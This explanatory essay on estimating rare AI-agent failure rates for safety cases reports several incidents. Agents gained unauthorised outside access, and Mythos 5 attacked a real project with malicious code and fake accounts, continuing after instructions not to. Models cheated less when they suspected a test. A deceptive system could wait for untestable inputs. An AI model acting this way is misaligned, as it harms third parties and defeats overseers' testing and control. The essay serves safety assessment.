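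The method's main limitation is that the training data must include the rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords, layouts and prompts, but only of the kinds they had used in training. A developer who already has examples of the rare kind can test the system on those separately and multiply the failure rate by the share of such inputs in real use. Retraining is more attractive when someone needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets, but it offers no assurance about kinds of input that nobody has thought of.

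A model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, because the score depends only on the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. They recommend checking for this with measurements not used in training. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

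### When near misses and failures have the same cause

A study that recorded 100 cars for about a year shows that extrapolation can fail badly when near misses differ from the real failure. It captured 14 rear-end crashes and 384 rear-end near-crashes. Of the near-crashes, 29 had radar data good enough to calculate a time to collision. From those 29, Jonasson and colleagues estimated that there should have been fewer than 0.1 crashes.

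All but two of the crashes had happened in stop-and-start traffic, while the usable near-crashes had all happened at higher speeds. This was probably partly because researchers identified near-crashes by looking for hard braking or sharp steering, and a driver who rolls slowly into the car in front may do neither. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, conclude that the crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance to improving safety. The near-crashes may still have been informative about serious collisions at speed, but the study had too few of those collisions to check. The relevance of a near miss therefore depends on how the tester has defined the failure.

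A near miss is good evidence about a failure if the same conditions produce both and they differ only by chance or degree. This is true of the imaginary agent with the same small risk on every task, but not of the one that always fails on a few tasks. The second agent's elicitation probability is zero on all other tasks, so there is no tail to extrapolate from.

Backups pose a similar problem in the deletion example. A usable backup either exists or does not, so a run with a destructive command and a sound backup can't be treated as slightly short of an irrecoverable loss. A tester could use the Gumbel-tail method to forecast the probability of a destructive command, then check how often backups are missing in the accounts with the highest scores. Using the average for all accounts would again assume that destructive commands and missing backups are independent.

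Before extending a line, the tester can check whether the kind of input changes as the scores rise. If most of the top 1% are cleanup tasks in test environments but most of the top 0.1% involve live credentials, the line combines data from two different problems. The tester can also remove a suspected cause of the real failure, such as credentials that reach live data, and measure the scores again. If the highest scores barely change, they probably reflect something other than that failure.

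## Using the estimate in a safety case

A failure rate justifies releasing an agent only if someone also explains why the evidence supports the number and why the number is low enough. Engineers in dangerous industries call this explanation a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

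A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that an agent deletes a customer's data in fewer than one in a million runs, and the evidence might be counts of component events. The argument explains why those counts imply that rate. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for omitting the argument, because the template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In an estimate from component events, omitting the argument would hide the weakest step, which is the decision to multiply the component probabilities.

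AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The claims in published templates are often not numerical. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template whose main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper distinguishes a probability inside the claim, such as one in a million, from the probability that the argument for the claim is right, and a developer needs both.

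### Auditing a claim of one in a million

Suppose a developer claims that the deletion happens in fewer than one in a million runs, because wide permissions (A), a delete command (B) and a missing backup (C) each occur in 1% of runs. The evidence is 100 occurrences of each event in 10,000 runs.

Even if the events are independent, these counts don't support the claim. The product equals the limit of one in a million, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. With a sampling error of 17%, the 95% upper bound is about 1.3 in a million.

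The developer also has to show that every route to the deletion goes through A, B and C. Test runs alone can't show this, because it would take about 3 million runs without a deletion to bound the unlisted routes at one in a million. The design of the system may help. If only the cloud provider's interface can delete live data, the developer can define B as any delete request that reaches the interface, whatever led to it. The developer would support this with a review of all credentials and attempts by outsiders to find another way in. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend outside reviewers who explicitly aim to find flaws in the argument. Without this evidence, the claim covers only the listed route, just as milestone estimates miss runs that skip a milestone. For all routes together, the developer then has only the direct count, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 3,300 if none of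 the 10,000 runs ended in a deletion.

The rates must also be measured in the states where they matter. If the three rates are measured separately, the Fréchet bounds allow a failure rate of up to 1%. The developer can tighten this bound by checking the logs for runs that contain both A and B. If there is only one such run, the 95% upper bound on the rate of A and B together, and therefore on the rate of deletion, is about 1 in 2,100. The developer could then restart runs to reach A and B in 100 different accounts, chosen in proportion to how often real runs would reach them, and try to restore each backup. If every restore succeeds, the upper bound on C in those states is 3%. Multiplying the two bounds gives about 1 in 70,000, with at least 90% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. This is respectable evidence, but the bound is still 14 times the claimed limit.

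The test runs also have to resemble real use. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers make their claims for a stated set of conditions, called the operational design domain. For an agent, these conditions would include the kinds of task, account and backup arrangement. Good evidence of resemblance would be test tasks sampled from recent use, and forecasts of common events that match their rates after release. OpenAI made the second check with Deployment Simulation. Without such evidence, the claim applies only to the tested tasks and accounts.

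The choice of population can change a rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only these four, or one in 120 million. Neither rate would be a good forecast for ordinary customers, because all four cases occurred in tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet although its instructions said it had no access.

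Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident, because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. A developer needs to test its labels for such omissions, and can do so by planting known delete commands in the logs and counting how many the grader finds. If the grader finds only 80% of each component event, the true rates are 1.25% instead of 1%, and their product is almost twice as high. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its monitor for cheating on known examples and still treats the rates it detects as lower bounds. Multiplying lower bounds for the component events cannot produce an upper bound for the failure. The check may also need repeating for each model, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening.

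Finally, the agent in use must be the one that was tested, because the estimate describes only that version. The developer should record the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and permissions, and repeat the measurements when any of them changes. If an update raises each of three component rates from 1% to 2%, their product rises eightfold. A thousand new runs would usually be enough to detect the change, because each event would occur about 20 times instead of 10.

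### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose the developer supplies all this evidence and arrives at a rate of one in a million. The argument could still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The probability of the failure itself is

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure given sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{failure given flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

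If there is a 1% chance that the decomposition is wrong, and the true rate in that case is 1 in 1,000, the second term is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the claimed rate. The total is about 11 in a million, and further work on the three component rates would hardly change it.

Even if a mistake is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but too low by far more. Ord and colleagues make the same point about any very low estimate.

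A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Work on rare AI failures contains mistakes too. Khanal and colleagues' bound for correlated errors fails on a two-step task, and the printed Gumbel-tail formula has a reversed sign.

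Doubts about the parts of an argument also accumulate. Barrett and colleagues found that seven components each need 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole. One of their methods adds the doubts together, which doesn't understate the total even if the doubts are related. If the developer is 99% sure of each of the five conditions in the audit, the total doubt could be as high as 5%. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, a 5% doubt would add 50 deletions per million runs.

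Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate these confidence levels, which makes the process easier to repeat but leaves it open to errors the models share. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment, so safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgements. Westover worries that companies under pressure to continue would then do so dangerously with a stamp of approval. The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 in the example are judgements of this kind, and a developer who wanted a lower total could easily choose smaller numbers.

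Ord and colleagues suggest adding a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two calculations that use the same logs and the same grader are not independent. Direct counting is a better second argument because it does not depend on the decomposition.

### Combining the argument with clean runs

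Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly provide one. Conservative inference requires only a partial belief, such as 99% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. It then uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit this belief. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the method and illustrated it on safety-critical systems.

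Let $x$ be the doubt about the argument and $y$ the failure rate that the argument supports. The most pessimistic prior gives probability $1-x$ to a rate of exactly $y$, and probability $x$ to some higher rate $q$. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,q\,(1-q)^n}{(1-x)\,(1-y)^n + x\,(1-q)^n}.$$

The worst value of $q$ is close to $1/n$. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the test, and a much lower one would add little to the total. With a 1% doubt, the highest expected rates are:

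| Runs without a failure | Argument supports 1 per million | Argument supports 0.1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,001 per million | 10,000 per million |
| 1,000 | 4.7 per million | 3.8 per million |
| 10,000 | 1.4 per million | 0.47 per million |
| 100,000 | 1.04 per million | 0.14 per million |

Ten thousand clean runs remove most of the doubt's effect on the expected rate, but the rate in the first column never falls below 1 per million. A developer who wants to claim less than that needs an argument for a lower rate, such as the 0.1 per million in the second column.

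A single deletion would greatly weaken the argument. If the true rate is either one in a million, as the argument claims, or one in 10,000, then observing one deletion in 10,000 runs reduces confidence in the argument from 99% to 73%.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to runs that may be correlated. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should eventually become less confident as clean runs accumulate. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. This is presumably because a long clean record is also consistent with a system whose runs all tend to have the same outcome and which has so far been in a safe condition.

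### Steps that an agent chooses together

The component events so far have been accidents that may share a cause, but an agent can also choose them as parts of one plan. Suppose that in one run in 50,000 an agent decides to destroy a customer's data, obtains the permissions, removes the backups and issues the delete command. This adds 20 deletions per million runs but raises the rate of each component event from 1% to only 1.002%. A tester who measured the events separately would need about 100 million runs to detect the increase, whereas about 150,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the complete failure at least once.

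An agent can behave dangerously without wanting to cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while working on a cybersecurity exercise for UK AISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and tried to manipulate other AI assistants. Each step served the exercise. Nobody could have estimated the rate of this attack by multiplying the rates at which models create accounts and submit faulty code in ordinary work.

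The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a useful estimate only has to reveal that a model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, and need not give the exact rate of accidents. Suppose that a catastrophic action requires 20 features of the model's internal activity to be present at once, and that each is present 1% of the time. If the features are independent, all 20 occur together with probability $10^{-40}$, which is effectively never. A model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe will do so far more often than this.

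An analogy with logical formulas shows why multiplying fails here. A formula might have 100 conditions, each of which holds for seven eighths of the settings of its three true-or-false variables. If the conditions share no variables, all 100 hold for about 1.6 settings in a million. But if one variable appears in every condition, and setting it to "true" satisfies them all, the formula holds for at least half of the settings. Multiplying gives a reasonable average for formulas chosen at random, but not a reasonable estimate for one chosen because it is easy to satisfy. Similarly, training selects a model for what it does, so its features may work together in ways that a random model's would not.

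The center hopes to find such structure by analysing the model's internal workings, without needing an input that causes the failure. The approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments when the center described it.

### When the model suspects a test

Deliberate behaviour also weakens the calculation based on clean runs, which assumes that a flaw would appear as often in tests as in use. If an agent misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, clean tests don't lower the probability that it has this flaw. A 1% chance that the agent is of this kind, and fails once in 1,000 real runs, still adds an expected ten deletions per million runs, however many tests it passes.

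Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in the reconstruction, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. In other work, UK AISI found that two models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected the models' behaviour.

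It is harder to measure how much this awareness changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's conduct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes a direct comparison on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task. The fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 may understate the effect, since the model could have suspected a test even without being told.

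Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted simulated copies of the incident after adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task with the same information, it continued the attack in every sample. It still did so in three of 25 samples after being explicitly told not to attack. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. A tester who used a model's stated judgement as a component event would therefore get the wrong conditional probability.

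### What tests can still bound

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs of the exercise. Repeated tests of the whole task can still reveal even serious misconduct when it is this common.

They can also limit rarer misconduct, as long as the agent sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Let $m$ be the share of test runs that the agent treats as real, and suppose that it behaves in those runs as it would with a customer. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in real use is

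$$\frac{3}{mn}.$$

If $m$ is 5%, 10,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.6%, which is 20 times weaker than the usual bound. The tester can tighten the bound by doing more runs or making the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup, and none of the models tested could reliably tell its runs from real deployment data. But a model may suspect a test without saying so, and overestimating $m$ makes the bound too low.

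Milder misconduct provides further evidence because it is common enough to compare between conditions. A tester can measure how often an agent cheats or exceeds its permissions as the signs of a test become less obvious. If the rate hardly changes, as with Fable 5.1, awareness of being tested probably has little effect on that behaviour. If it rises steeply, the tester should expect the tests to underestimate more serious misconduct too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, though good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight.

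These methods fail if $m$ is zero. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive system that waits for an input that it knows it will encounter but that testers cannot produce. A detector that occasionally recognises a harmful action would still help, but one that the system knows it can always fool would not. In such cases, a safety case has to rely on what the agent can do. If the agent cannot reach the backups, the developer can make a claim about irrecoverable deletion without knowing the agent's intentions. Feakins and colleagues similarly point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

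### Reporting the estimate

A reader should be able to see which parts of an estimate come from counting and which from assumptions. For the audited claim, a report might contain the following entries. The validation results are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes a customer's live data, and no copy exists from which anyone can restore it |
| Unit | One run, on tasks and accounts sampled from last month's use |
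| Method | Count A and B together in 10,000 runs, then try to restore backups in 100 accounts where restarted runs reached both |
| Dependence assumption | None between A, B and C, but every deletion must go through the provider's interface, and the agent must behave in tests as it does in use |
| Bound | Below 1 in 70,000 with at least 90% confidence; below 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence if another route exists |
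| Validation | The same method predicted 8 overwritten files in 10,000 new runs, and testers counted 11; the grader found all 100 planted delete commands |
| Triggers for re-estimation | A new model, system prompt, tool, permission or backup arrangement; a doubled component rate; any deletion; any near miss by an unlisted route; six months since the last estimate |

The developer should set the triggers before release, when there is less temptation to explain away a bad result. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should remain in use from the start of development until the system is retired. OpenAI has accepted a version of this for its reports under European rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must consider updating them at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities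 or new integrations increase the risk. An agent's failure rate can change within six months, for example when a customer gives the agent a new credential.
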